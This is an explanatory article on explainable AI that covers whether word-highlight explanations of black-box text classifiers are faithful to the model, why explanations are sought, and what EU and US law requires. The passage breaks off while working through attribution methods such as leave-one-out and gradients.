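# Explanations of black-box decisions: why they are asked for, and whether highlighted evidence is faithful to the model

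## Black-box decisions, highlighted words and faithfulness

Explainable artificial intelligence is a field of research that tries to show people why a machine-learning system made a particular decision. People mostly want explanations for black boxes, which are systems whose inputs and outputs they can see but whose reasons for a decision they can't. When the input is text, a separate procedure usually explains the decision by highlighting the words that supposedly led to it. The explanation is faithful if those words really did lead to the decision, which is surprisingly hard to determine.

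In *Beyond Accuracy*, Dhara and Sheth (2026) trained a classifier on 20,000 reader comments from news websites and examined its mistakes. One was a sarcastic remark that "Lady" Hillary enjoys looking down on "us poor, deplorable masses", which the classifier flagged as toxic although the dataset lists it as non-toxic. Suppose a site rejects this comment and marks the words "Lady", "poor" and "deplorable" as the reason. The writer may find this explanation convincing or ridiculous, but neither reaction shows whether it is true.

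### From a comment to a score

The classifier is an adapted version of RoBERTa, a language model from 2019. It splits the comment into words and pieces of words and replaces each piece with a list of numbers. A stack of layers then recalculates every list from all the others, so the numbers for "deplorable" also depend on "Lady" and "masses". A last step uses the list at one reserved position to compute a score between 0 and 1, the estimated probability that the comment is toxic. The site rejects the comment if the score passes a threshold, say 0.5.

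Nobody wrote a rule about any of these words. Training adjusts roughly 125 million numerical weights until the scores fit the labels of the example comments. On 4,000 new comments, the classifier was right 94 percent of the time. A program that let everything through would have been right 92 percent of the time, since 3,684 of the comments were non-toxic. The accuracy figure also doesn't show which words mattered in a single decision.

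*A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2018) calls a classifier a black box when people cannot understand the reasoning behind it and its output gives no clue to that reasoning. A company can create a black box by keeping its model secret, but a public model can be one too. RoBERTa is still a black box even though anyone can download it and print every weight. The survey contrasts these systems with a few kinds of model that people can follow directly, including short lists of if-then rules and linear models. A linear model gives each word a fixed number of points and adds them up, so the points fully explain the score. If "deplorable" is worth 0.4 points, it added 0.4 to the total.

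A black box doesn't show how it reached a decision, so someone has to produce the explanation by other means. *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP* (Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch, 2022), a survey of explanation methods for language-processing models, distinguishes post-hoc explanations, which an external method produces after the prediction, from built-in ones, which the model produces along with it. Highlights are typically post-hoc. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026), the most common methods give each word an attribution score, a number meant to measure how much the word contributed to the decision. The words with the highest scores make up the highlight.

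The explanation comes from a second procedure, which can make errors even when the classifier's behavior is unchanged. Dhara and Sheth ran two explanation methods on their classifier. One concentrated its scores on a few explicit words, and the other spread them across the comment.

### Faithful and plausible highlights

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning process. Earlier work had often conflated the two.

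A toy classifier shows how far the two can part. Let it reject every comment that contains the word "mayor" and accept all others, perhaps because most comments about the mayor in its training data were abusive. It receives the comment "The mayor is an idiot", and two explanation methods mark different words:

- The mayor is an **idiot**.
- The **mayor** is an idiot.

Suppose a classifier rejects the comment "The mayor is an idiot" because it contains the word "mayor", and would also have rejected "The mayor is a saint". Highlighting "idiot" is plausible, since almost anyone would accept it as the reason, but it is unfaithful because that word didn't cause the rejection. Highlighting "mayor" is faithful, but so implausible that a moderator would probably conclude the explanation software had broken.

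That conclusion would be a mistake. Lyu and colleagues point out that an odd-looking highlight has two possible causes: the model may really rely on odd words, or the highlight may be unfaithful to a sensible model. In one of Dhara and Sheth's cases, the classifier correctly judged a comment non-toxic with 99.7 percent confidence, but an explanation method gave its highest scores to "away", "war" and "to". Their study doesn't show which cause applies, because they examined their cases by eye instead of running faithfulness tests.

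### Why agreement with people is the wrong measure

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that counting how often an explanation highlights the words people say make the comment toxic measures its plausibility, not its faithfulness. People cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful, they argue, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. For the same reason, nobody can supply a set of correct highlights to compare with. Jacovi and Goldberg also object to tests that rely on the correct answers to the task, since a model's mistakes need explaining as much as its successes do, and a faithful account of a mistake may well look wrong.

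If we count agreement as even some evidence because an accurate classifier probably relies on roughly the same words as people do, we assume that the classifier decides on proper grounds, which the explanation was supposed to check. The mayor classifier would also be accurate on any website where people write about the mayor mainly to abuse him.

An explanation can help people make better decisions without being faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users trust the nicer-looking highlights, so they get better at telling good outputs from bad ones, even though none of the highlights show how the model reached its decision. The danger is greater when people rely on the explanation itself. In their example, a judge reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and believes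 the explanation attached to it. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind in that situation.

Human marks also vary more than the method assumes. *Disagreeing Rationales* (Muscato, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a collection of 20,000 social media posts in which three people labeled each post and marked the words behind their label. Agreement on the marked words was 0.49, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. In one post about immigration, only one of the three annotators marked "idiot". The paper also compares two ways of training a classifier on such marks. One produced highlights closer to the human ones on both of the paper's datasets, while the other did better on its graded measures of faithfulness. Those measures are imperfect, but the result is what one would expect if matching human highlights and being faithful to the model are separate qualities.

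### Two meanings of fidelity

The literature also uses the word "fidelity", in different senses. Applied to a system, it can mean that the system keeps to its task. A deployed moderation system has fidelity in this sense if it rejects comments because they are abusive, rather than because of an accident of its training data, such as the word "mayor". Researchers call a pattern like that a shortcut, because it predicts the answer without being a proper reason for it. Lyu and colleagues mention an example from a standard task in which the model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first. Models that saw only the second sentence still did fairly well.

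The fidelity of an explanation is how closely it matches the model. Guidotti and colleagues define it for explanations that are themselves simple models imitating the black box. Fidelity compares the imitation's outputs with the black box's, whereas accuracy compares them with the true labels. Suppose the black box gets 10 of 100 comments wrong, and the imitation reproduces 98 of its decisions, including all 10 mistakes. The copied mistakes rightly count toward the imitation's fidelity, which is 0.98, while its accuracy is only 0.88.

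From here on, "faithfulness" means the match between an explanation and the model, and "fidelity in deployment" means the match between the system and its task. Either can be present without the other. For example, a highlight on "mayor" is faithful to a classifier that has no fidelity in deployment. That highlight is especially useful to a moderator because it exposes the classifier's fault.

### What the marking is supposed to mean

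Even apart from plausibility, "these three words are the reason" is ambiguous. It may mean that the score depends on the words, so that removing them lowers it. It may also mean that the words are enough, so that the score stays high when the rest are deleted. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, observe that nothing in a highlight shows which reading is right.

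The readings can conflict for the same highlight. Suppose a comment contains two insults, "idiot" and "moron", and scores 0.96. Without "idiot" it still scores 0.94, because "moron" remains, and "idiot" on its own scores 0.95. Highlighting "idiot" is correct if it means the word is enough for a high score, but wrong if it means the score depends on the word. The highlight would mislead a writer who wants to rephrase the comment so that it passes, because they need to know what the score depends on.

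In a second paper, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) used highlights as their case study and had already called the requirement of faithfulness "vague and incomplete". Shanklin and colleagues accept this and conclude that the use of the explanation has to supply what the requirement leaves out.

### Testing without an answer key

Even when a company publishes its model, researchers can't simply look up the true reason for a decision, because, according to Sun, the decision process is not directly observable. They can observe and record every number that RoBERTa computes on the way to a score, but they have no way to translate those numbers into reasons. The layers mix the words together from the start, and the program never stores a list of the ones that counted. The toy classifier was easy to judge only because its rule was known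 beforehand.

Every test is therefore indirect. The tester predicts what should happen if the highlight is faithful, then checks whether it does. *ToxiTrace* (2026), a paper on a toxicity detector for Chinese, masked the highlighted passages and measured how far the predicted toxicity fell. A large fall is evidence that the highlight is faithful, but Lyu and colleagues warn that the score may also fall because masked text is unlike anything the model saw in training.

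Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, raise a more basic objection to tests of explanations that a model writes out in sentences. They argue that a test which looks only at outputs checks whether those outputs are consistent with one another, not whether they reflect the model's reasoning. How much this matters depends on what an explanation should be faithful to. Outputs are the right thing to test if it is the model's behavior, as Shanklin and colleagues hold, but they are only indirect evidence of its internal process.

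Jacovi and Goldberg identify three assumptions behind existing tests of faithfulness. One of them, the model assumption, is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. Under this assumption, a method is unfaithful if it highlights different words for two models with identical outputs. Lyu and colleagues find this assumption hard to accept because many sorting programs return the same list by entirely different procedures, and it would be strange to demand one explanation for all of them.

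According to the prediction assumption, a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. So if a small change to a comment moves the highlights a lot, that counts against the highlighting method. This test is awkward to apply to text, where swapping even one word is quite a large change.

Tests that erase the highlighted words rely on the linearity assumption that some parts of the input matter more than others and that each part contributes independently. The phrase "not an idiot" casts doubt on this assumption because the effect of "idiot" depends on "not". Jacovi and Goldberg report the assumption without endorsing it.

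*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) later proposed a test that avoids comparing reasoning processes. It starts from the principle that a faithful explanation should make its reader better at guessing what the model does with similar inputs. In the toy case, someone who has seen "mayor" marked will correctly expect the classifier to reject "The mayor is a saint", while someone who has seen "idiot" marked will wrongly expect it to accept the comment. If the observer is a person, however, plausibility again affects the result. Lyu and colleagues note that people may fail to predict the model because the explanation is unfaithful or because they could not follow it.

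### Faithfulness as a matter of degree

Most of these tests are better at refuting than at confirming. One clear counterexample shows that a method is not always faithful, but a method that passes many tests may still fail elsewhere. Jacovi and Goldberg thought it unproductive for researchers to keep refuting one method after another in this way, because the outcome was never in doubt. An explanation simplifies the model, so it must lose something, and for some inputs the loss will show. For example, deleting words from a 20-word comment can produce about a million shorter texts, and the classifier has a score for each. The comment has only 1,140 possible three-word highlights, so no highlight can convey all of those scores.

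They propose asking how faithful an explanation is, and whether that is enough for it to be useful in practice. Faithfulness might vary by model and task, so a method might work well for film reviews and badly for question answering. It might also vary by input, so people could rely on a method for certain kinds of comment, or even for a single decision, without trusting it for every input. They leave the formal definition as a challenge for the field.

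*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines attribution scores as faithful only relative to a particular model, a stated set of interventions (such as masking a word) and a tolerance for error. It also requires that training has prepared the model for those interventions, which is meant to address the problem of testing a model on texts with missing words. The tolerance makes faithfulness a matter of degree, but someone has to choose it, and a tolerance that suits a developer looking for bugs may be much too loose for a person who wants to contest a rejection.

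## Deciding what the explanation is needed for

How faithful an explanation must be depends on what it is for, and people ask for explanations for different reasons. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2018) criticized researchers for calling their models interpretable without saying what they meant. Some meant that a person could work through the model's whole calculation, while others meant only that the model came with post-hoc explanations. They also had different aims, such as getting users to trust the model or checking that it was fair.

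Krishnan (2020), in *Against Interpretability*, objects that an explanation is a means to some other end, and that if people can reach that end by testing the system or auditing its results, the black box matters less than it seems to. Anyone who calls for explanations has to answer this objection separately for each end. The most common ends are fidelity in deployment, fair treatment and the chance to contest a decision.

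### Shortcuts that test accuracy hides

The argument from fidelity in deployment has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People should rely on a system only if it decides on the grounds its task calls for.
2. High accuracy on test data doesn't show that it does, because the test data usually contain the same shortcuts as the training data.
3. A faithful explanation shows the grounds of a decision.
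4. So people should have faithful explanations of a system's decisions before they rely on it.

The usual evidence for the second premise is a story about asthma. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes a 1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. A neural network ranked patients by risk better than the project's other models, scoring 0.86 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. Logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up points for each feature, scored 0.77.

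Another program in the project learned if-then rules from the same data, and one of its rules was that asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than pneumonia patients in general. A hospital that followed the rule would have sent these patients home, taking away the treatment that had made them low-risk. The researchers assumed that the neural network had learned the same pattern, and they chose logistic regression instead because they couldn't see what else the network had learned.

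No accuracy test on the hospital's records would have caught this. The test patients with asthma had also received intensive care, so "low risk" was the correct prediction for them. The prediction becomes dangerous only when someone uses it to decide who gets treated.

The story is weaker evidence for the third premise, because nobody explained the neural network. The warning came from a different model that people could read, and the claim about the network was an inference from it. Caruana and colleagues later trained a model on the records of 14,199 pneumonia patients, using a method whose graphs show a doctor how each feature changes the risk. The asthma pattern appeared there too. The case therefore shows the value of reading a model directly. This is closer to computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's argument that people should use readable models for important decisions instead of explaining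 black boxes afterwards.

An experiment in *"Why Should I Trust You?"* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) comes closer to testing the third premise. The researchers deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 other photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

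Twenty-seven graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning then looked at ten pictures that the classifier had labeled as wolf or husky. Eight labels were right. The classifier had mistaken one wolf without snow for a husky and one husky in snow for a wolf. Before seeing any explanation, 10 of the 27 students trusted the classifier to work well in the real world, and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. The students then saw the same pictures with highlights from LIME, an explanation method that marks the parts of an image that count most toward the answer. Afterward, 3 students trusted the classifier, and 25 mentioned snow.

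That is a large change, but the same students answered twice, and no comparison group simply looked at the pictures again. The fault was also easy to spot, since almost half of the students had thought of snow without any help. The experiment does illustrate why this purpose requires faithfulness, because if LIME had marked the animals' faces, the students would have had a reason to trust a classifier that ignored faces.

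London (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, rejects the conclusion for medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and plausible theories about how treatments work have often misled them. They were justified in prescribing aspirin because they had evidence that it helped. London argues that people should judge a diagnostic system the same way, by whether careful studies have confirmed its accuracy for its intended use.

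Huang and Grote (2026) give the reasoning for this view in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*. A model's error rate on new data is a good estimate of its error rate in use if the test set is large enough and the cases in use come from the same distribution. The estimate is based on the model's track record, so it doesn't require anyone to understand how the model works. They add that models often fail in use, either because the population has changed or because the model relied on confounding information. Some researchers therefore use explanations to look for such failures. Others, whom Huang and Grote also cite, regard explanations as a sanity check and think that cleaner data, or software that detects unusual inputs, would help more.

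The asthma case shows that London's standard would have to involve more than a track record of correct predictions, since the faulty model's predictions were correct. The comparison with aspirin suggests something more like a drug trial, in which some hospitals act on the model's advice and researchers count the deaths. Such a trial would probably have exposed the fault, but only after patients with asthma had gone home untreated. Reading the rule cost less and harmed nobody, although it took someone who knew how hospitals treat asthma to see the error.

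Krishnan's objection partly applies here too. Ribeiro and colleagues could have exposed their classifier's reliance on snow without highlights, by testing it on huskies in snow and wolves on grass. A moderation site could do the same with the "mayor" classifier by trying it on polite comments about the mayor. But someone has to suspect snow, or the word "mayor", before they can collect the right test cases. A faithful explanation can point to a shortcut nobody had thought of. An ordinary test on new cases can then confirm the suspicion, and will be more convincing than the highlight.

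### Finding unequal treatment

*Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a report by the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that consumers need explanations to detect discrimination, which can't be corrected until it is found. According to the report, a person who is refused a bank loan usually sees only their own case, so they can't tell whether the refusal was lawful or based on their sex or race unless they learn the grounds.

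*Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* (Górski, 2026) describes the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which opaque risk-assessment tools contributed to discriminatory treatment of families, and officials accepted the results because the computer had produced them. Górski also points out that seemingly neutral data can bring race or gender into a credit score. A feature that does this is a proxy. A postcode, for example, can be a proxy for race in a city where different racial groups live in different districts.

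The objection is that people can often find unequal treatment by looking at results. Suppose a lender approves 60 percent of men and 40 percent of women with the same incomes and repayment histories. An auditor can see that something is wrong without knowing how the model works, and can also test it without that knowledge by changing the sex recorded on each application, running the model again and counting how many decisions change.

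An auditor who compares groups needs to know each person's group, but companies often avoid collecting that information because privacy law restricts its use. The EU loosened this restriction in July 2026. Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the new rule, which lets providers of high-risk AI systems process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias.

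Proxies complicate both methods. Changing the recorded sex on an application has no effect on a model that infers sex from other features. A faithful highlight on "postcode" doesn't show whether the postcode is standing in for race or for something the lender may consider. The auditor can use the highlight to choose which feature to investigate, but needs statistics about who lives in each postcode to work out whether it is a proxy.

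Some unfairness wouldn't show up in any explanation of a single decision. Huang and Grote mention a health-care system that predicted patients' future costs as a stand-in for their medical needs. Costs can be a poor measure of need, for instance when a group of patients receives less care than it should. Each highlight might then be a faithful account of why the model predicted low costs for a patient. The mistake was to predict costs instead of needs, which people can discover by reading a description of what the model predicts.

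If a woman complains that a lender refused her because of her sex, a gap between men's and women's approval rates doesn't show that sex decided her application, because the lender might have refused her anyway for her debts. To settle the complaint, someone has to find out what the model used in her case, either from a faithful explanation or by changing her data and rerunning the model. A merely plausible explanation would harm her. If the model refused her because she is a woman but the explanation cites her short credit history, the lender appears innocent and she loses her evidence.

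### Reasons to contest a decision

*The Right to Explanation* (Vredenburgh, 2022) starts from people's interest in looking after themselves within the institutions that govern their lives. Huang and Grote summarize the idea as "informed self-advocacy". People need to be able to plan toward a good decision and to challenge a bad one, and they can't do either well without knowing how the institution decides. Since the institution holds that information, it owes them an explanation.

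*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2018) proposed explanations that describe a change to the input that would have changed the decision, such as "you would have received the loan if your income had been $5,000 higher". Anyone with access to the model can check this statement by entering the higher income. The statement can be true of the model's behavior without showing which features counted most. Several such statements can also be true at once, and the applicant may hear only one.

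The literature uses "recourse" to mean getting a better decision next time, which is different from challenging the decision already made. In an example from Huang and Grote, a rejected job applicant learns that one more internship would have earned an interview. The applicant can use this to plan while accepting that the rejection was correct. To contest the rejection, the applicant needs information that supports a demand to revoke it.

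Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, argue that the usual explanations don't provide this. They distinguish two ways a decision can be wrong. Suppose a bank lends only to people whose chance of repaying is above 80 percent. A refusal is wrong in one sense if the applicant would have repaid, and in another if the applicant's data support a chance above 80 percent but the model estimated less. Someone with a 60 percent chance may well repay, so a bank can follow its rule correctly and still refuse a person who would have repaid.

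Suppose an explanation shows that asking for a larger loan would have raised an applicant's score. This looks absurd, so she takes it to the bank as proof that the model is broken. Freiesleben and colleagues show that, even if her intuition about loans is correct, the explanation proves only that the model is wrong about someone with data similar to hers. It may still be right about her. For instance, it might score people who ask for €12,000 too highly but score her request for €10,000 correctly. Most models are wrong somewhere, so the bank has little reason to reverse its decision.

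Even this weak conclusion requires a faithful explanation. To explain a credit decision, LIME fits a simple linear formula to the model's scores for slightly altered versions of the application. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that a suspicious slope in the formula reveals an error nearby if two conditions hold. The alterations to different features must be independent, and the formula's average squared error must be smaller than the variance that the suspicious feature contributes to the formula's output.

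If the model's scores were all correct, they would never rise with the size of the loan. A formula that rises with loan size would then miss those scores by at least as much as its loan-size term varies. If the formula fits better than that, the model's scores can't all be correct. If it fits worse, the strange slope may come from the explanation, and the applicant has no evidence against the model.

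They propose three kinds of evidence that would be better grounds for reversing a decision:

- **Disagreement among equally good models.** The bank could have ended up with a different model by changing arbitrary settings, such as the random numbers used in training. Suppose it trains 100 models in this way, and 70 refuse the applicant while 30 accept her. Whichever answer her data support, at least 30 of the models are wrong. If the bank's own model is a random draw from the same process, the chance that it is wrong about her is at least about 30 percent.
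- **Errors in the data.** The bank may have attached a court judgment to her file that concerns another person with the same name. She can discover this if the bank shows her the data it used and lets her rerun the model with corrected values.
- **Evidence that the model never considered.** A student whom software accuses of cheating may have dated drafts and handwritten notes. The accusation may have been reasonable given what the software could see, and the drafts can still overturn it.

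An applicant can use any of these without knowing which features the model relied on, so none of them depends on a faithful highlight. Huang and Grote similarly find counterfactual explanations an inefficient way to detect errors in the data or the computation. They suggest letting people choose a limited number of changes to try.

All this would cost money. Freiesleben and colleagues concede that training extra models is a burden and that letting applicants query the model may expose trade secrets. But they argue that if an institution can't support people who contest its decisions, perhaps it shouldn't automate those decisions.

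Their argument concerns mistaken estimates and sets discrimination aside, so it leaves an important role for explanations. Suppose a faithful explanation shows that the bank refused a woman because of her sex. She doesn't have to prove that she would have repaid, because refusing her on that ground was unlawful. Her case depends on whether the explanation is faithful. A highlight may also save time finding bad data. An applicant with 40 entries in her file should start with the two highlighted as reasons for her refusal, but if the highlight is unfaithful she will check the wrong ones.

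Górski, by contrast, argues that a bank should give its customers a justification instead of a technical explanation. People expect a judge to state the facts, cite the law and show how the ruling follows, even if intuition or mood also influenced it. They don't ask for a record of the judge's brain activity. A bank should likewise give the facts of the case, the relevant rules and an argument that connects them. Górski also reports a study in which lawyers received passages of text with the most relevant fragments marked. They were unsure how to interpret the marks, because they were used to facts and chains of argument.

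According to Huang and Grote, critics of a right to explanation say it would hold algorithms to a stricter standard of transparency than the human officials they replace.

A justification can be useful without being faithful to the model. If the bank says that the applicant's debts exceed its limit, she can check the debts and the limit, and a reviewer can check whether the refusal follows. But the bank could refuse her for a forbidden reason and cite only permitted ones in its justification. The judge comparison doesn't remove this worry, since a biased judge can do the same. Górski's proposal therefore suits a dispute about whether the bank could properly refuse the loan, but it is much less help to someone who suspects that the stated reason is a pretext.

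### What European law requires

The EU's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. Lawyers long disagreed about whether this was a right to an explanation. The Court of Justice of the EU ruled that it was in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case about a customer referred to as CK.

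An Austrian mobile phone company refused CK a contract costing €10 a month because the credit-assessment firm Dun & Bradstreet had automatically rated her a poor risk. When CK asked how it had reached this rating, the firm told her that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight, and sent her a score that showed very good credit standing. The Austrian court that referred the case saw clear signs that this information was false, because the firm had actually profiled her as unable to pay €10 a month.

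The explanation in this real dispute was apparently unfaithful, and the problem was noticed because the explanation contradicted the decision it was supposed to explain. If the firm had sent CK a low score and a false but believable reason, she would have had no such clue.

The Austrian court's expert thought CK should be able to check the firm's explanation, and proposed that Dun & Bradstreet disclose her data, the formula, the value assigned to each factor and the ranges that received the same value. The expert also proposed that the firm list the scores it had calculated by the same rule during the six months before and after CK's. A reader could use that list to test whether the explanation was faithful, that is, whether the stated rule produced the firm's results.

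On 27 February 2025 the Court of Justice of the EU held that people in CK's position have a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. It reasoned that people can't make full use of their right to challenge a decision if they don't understand the reasons for it. The Court also held that a complex formula or a detailed description of every step isn't enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. Its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that it could be appropriate to tell people how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. This is a counterfactual explanation.

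According to the same release, a company that considers the information a trade secret must give it to the competent authority or court, which decides how much the customer may see. So someone outside the company can compare the explanation with the model even when the customer can't.

The phrase "actually applied" in effect requires faithfulness, although the Court doesn't use that word. A company that gives a convincing but false account hasn't described what it actually applied. The account must also be concise, so it can't be completely faithful, and the ruling sets no numerical limit on error. It also doesn't specify whether a highlight should mark the features that are necessary for the score or those that are enough to produce it.

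The GDPR right applies to decisions based solely on automated processing. This limit once looked easy to exploit, because a lender could buy a score from another firm and claim that its own employee had made the decision. In the earlier *SCHUFA* case of 2023, the Court closed most of this gap by treating the score itself as a decision if the lender draws strongly on it. Freiesleben and colleagues read the GDPR more broadly still, going beyond any ruling they cite. They argue that its right to express a point of view supports a right to submit new evidence, and that a right to explanation could include information about disagreement among equally good models.

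Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a separate right to an explanation when an organization makes a decision that significantly affects them on the basis of certain high-risk systems, such as hiring software. They may obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision (European Commission, AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*). Under a recital of the Act, the explanation should give people a basis for exercising their rights (reproduced by Springlex, 2024). An explanation that misreports the main elements would hardly do that, but Article 86 contains no equivalent of "actually applied". An employer might describe the main elements of its own decision and say little about what the software relied on.

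It isn't entirely clear whether this right already has practical effect. The Digital Omnibus, a regulation that amended the AI Act in July 2026, postponed the main rules for hiring software and similar systems to 2 December 2027. The postponement covers the first three sections of Chapter III, but Article 86 is in Chapter IX. The Council of the EU (2026) explained in the preamble that technical standards and national authorities were late, while the Act's general starting date remained 2 August 2026. According to the legal briefing *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), provisions that the Omnibus didn't postpone apply from that date. On this reading, the right in Article 86 has applied since August 2026.

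An employer could argue that no system counts as high-risk yet, because the rules for classifying a system as high-risk are in one of the postponed sections. The amended text, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, also exempts operators of high-risk systems already on the market before the high-risk rules apply, unless the design later changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030. A private employer that keeps using its existing software unchanged may therefore never owe an explanation under Article 86, although the GDPR may still require one.

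Górski argues that for consumer loans, the 2023 Consumer Credit Directive applies instead of Article 86, which applies only where EU law doesn't already provide a right to an explanation. The directive gives borrowers a right to a clear and comprehensible explanation of how the lender assessed their creditworthiness, including the logic of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. Member states have to apply it from 20 November 2026. The directive covers more cases than the GDPR, because automated processing only has to have played some part in the assessment.

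Górski finds the content of this right vague, since "logic" could mean a notice that the bank used AI, a list of the data it considered, or the complete formulas. Before the 2025 ruling, a Dutch appeal court had required a company to disclose only the weights its system gave to each factor across all cases. Such figures can be accurate and still mislead an individual because, as Górski notes, a model may give income half the weight overall while credit history decides a particular application. The Court of Justice's wording refers to the use of a person's data to reach a specific result, which seems to require more than an overall average. Since the directive borrows much of its language from the GDPR, courts may well read it the same way.

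### What American law requires

Colorado passed the first broad American state law on high-risk AI in 2024. Under the original version, a company that used such a system to deny someone a job or a loan had to state the principal reasons and how much the system had contributed. The person could also correct wrong data and appeal. The legislature has since amended the law, and the new version takes effect on 1 January 2027.

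Federal law has for decades required lenders to give reasons when they refuse credit. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the lender must give the applicant the specific principal reasons or tell them that they can ask for these. Saying that the applicant failed to reach the required score isn't enough. Under the official commentary on the regulation, the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". If the lender used a scoring system, it may name only factors that the system scored, and it must name every factor that was a principal reason, even if the applicant won't see what that factor has to do with repaying a loan. The commentary's example is the age of a car.

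Neither this commentary nor the EU texts use "faithful" in the technical sense, but the commentary comes closest to defining it. It puts accuracy ahead of plausibility, since a lender has to report the real reason even if it seems odd. Like a highlight, though, the notice doesn't have to explain how or why the factor counted against the applicant.

In a 2022 circular applying the rule to complex models, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which is responsible for the regulation, said that a lender can't excuse a missing or vague reason on the grounds that its model is too opaque to understand. The bureau added in a footnote that post-hoc explanation methods only approximate the model, so a lender that uses them must be able to validate the approximation, which may be impossible with some models. The circular is guidance, so the bureau can withdraw it without changing the regulation.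 That would remove the explicit warning about post-hoc methods, but lenders would still have to state their reasons accurately.

Accuracy alone doesn't always determine which reasons a lender should give. The commentary accepts more than one method of choosing them. The lender may look for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below people who only just passed, or furthest below the average of all applicants. Suppose an applicant gets 10 points for income and 12 for credit history:

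| | Income | Credit history |
|---|---|---|
| The applicant | 10 | 12 |
| Average of those who only just passed | 14 | 20 |
| Average of all applicants | 22 | 19 |

Compared with people who only just passed, she is 4 points behind on income and 8 behind on credit history, so the main reason is her credit history. Compared with all applicants, she is 12 points behind on income and 7 behind on credit history, so the main reason is her income. The scoring system is completely transparent, and both answers describe it correctly. They differ because they use different baselines. Methods for highlighting words also require a choice of baseline.

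## Computing the highlights

An attribution score, like a lender's reasons for refusing credit, comes from a comparison, so whoever computes it has to choose what to compare the text with. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) showed that 26 published methods all simulate the removal of features, but make different choices about how to remove a feature, which model output to track, and how to turn changes in that output into one score per feature.

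A very small rule is enough to make the main methods disagree. It scores a text as good × (1 − 2 × not), counting each word as 1 if it is present and 0 if it is absent. Only four texts are possible:

| Text | good | not | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| good | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| not | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| not good | 1 | 1 | −1 |

Anyone can read this rule, so it isn't a black box. Even so, some methods assign "good" a contribution of −1 to the score of "not good", while others assign it 0. In the formulas below, f(x) is the model's score for the text x, and i is one of the words in x.

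### Leaving one word out

The most direct method removes a word, runs the model again and records the difference:

score of word i = f(x) − f(x without i)

For "not good", the calculation is:

- good: f(not good) − f(not) = −1 − 0 = −1
- not: f(not good) − f(good) = −1 − 1 = −2

Each number is the change in the model's output when that word alone is removed. A comment of 20 words takes 21 runs of the model, one for the full text and one for each missing word.

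The method underrates a word when other words support the same decision. In the earlier comment with two insults, "idiot" gets only 0.02 because "moron" keeps the score high without it. In *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016) therefore also trained a program to search for the smallest set of words whose removal changes the decision.

For single words, they took the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct label and measured its change relative to its original value, rather than the plain difference in score. On that scale, a fall from 99 to 89 percent counts about 30 times as much as a fall from 60 to 50 percent. Because they tracked the correct label, their scores for a mistaken decision show which words misled the model. In the film review "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer", for example,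 the model did better without "bonehead".

How the word is removed also matters. A programmer can delete it and close the gap, put a neutral placeholder in its position, replace its list of numbers with zeros, or try many substitute words and average the scores. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) treats these replacements as special cases of one procedure, in which a fixed placeholder is a substitute chosen with a probability of 100 percent.

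Suppose we replace "idiot" in "You are an idiot" with other words. If the substitutes are words people often write after "You are an", many will be insults and the toxicity score will barely fall. If they are random dictionary words, it will fall a lot. The first result shows how much "idiot" adds to what the rest of the sentence already suggests, and the second shows how the model reacts to an unrelated word in its place.

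### Gradients

A gradient measures how fast the score changes when we change an input slightly. To compute it for the small rule, we have to let "good" and "not" take values between 0 and 1, as if a word could be half present. At "not good", where both are 1, the slopes are:

- good: ∂f/∂good = 1 − 2 × not = −1
- not: ∂f/∂not = −2 × good = −2

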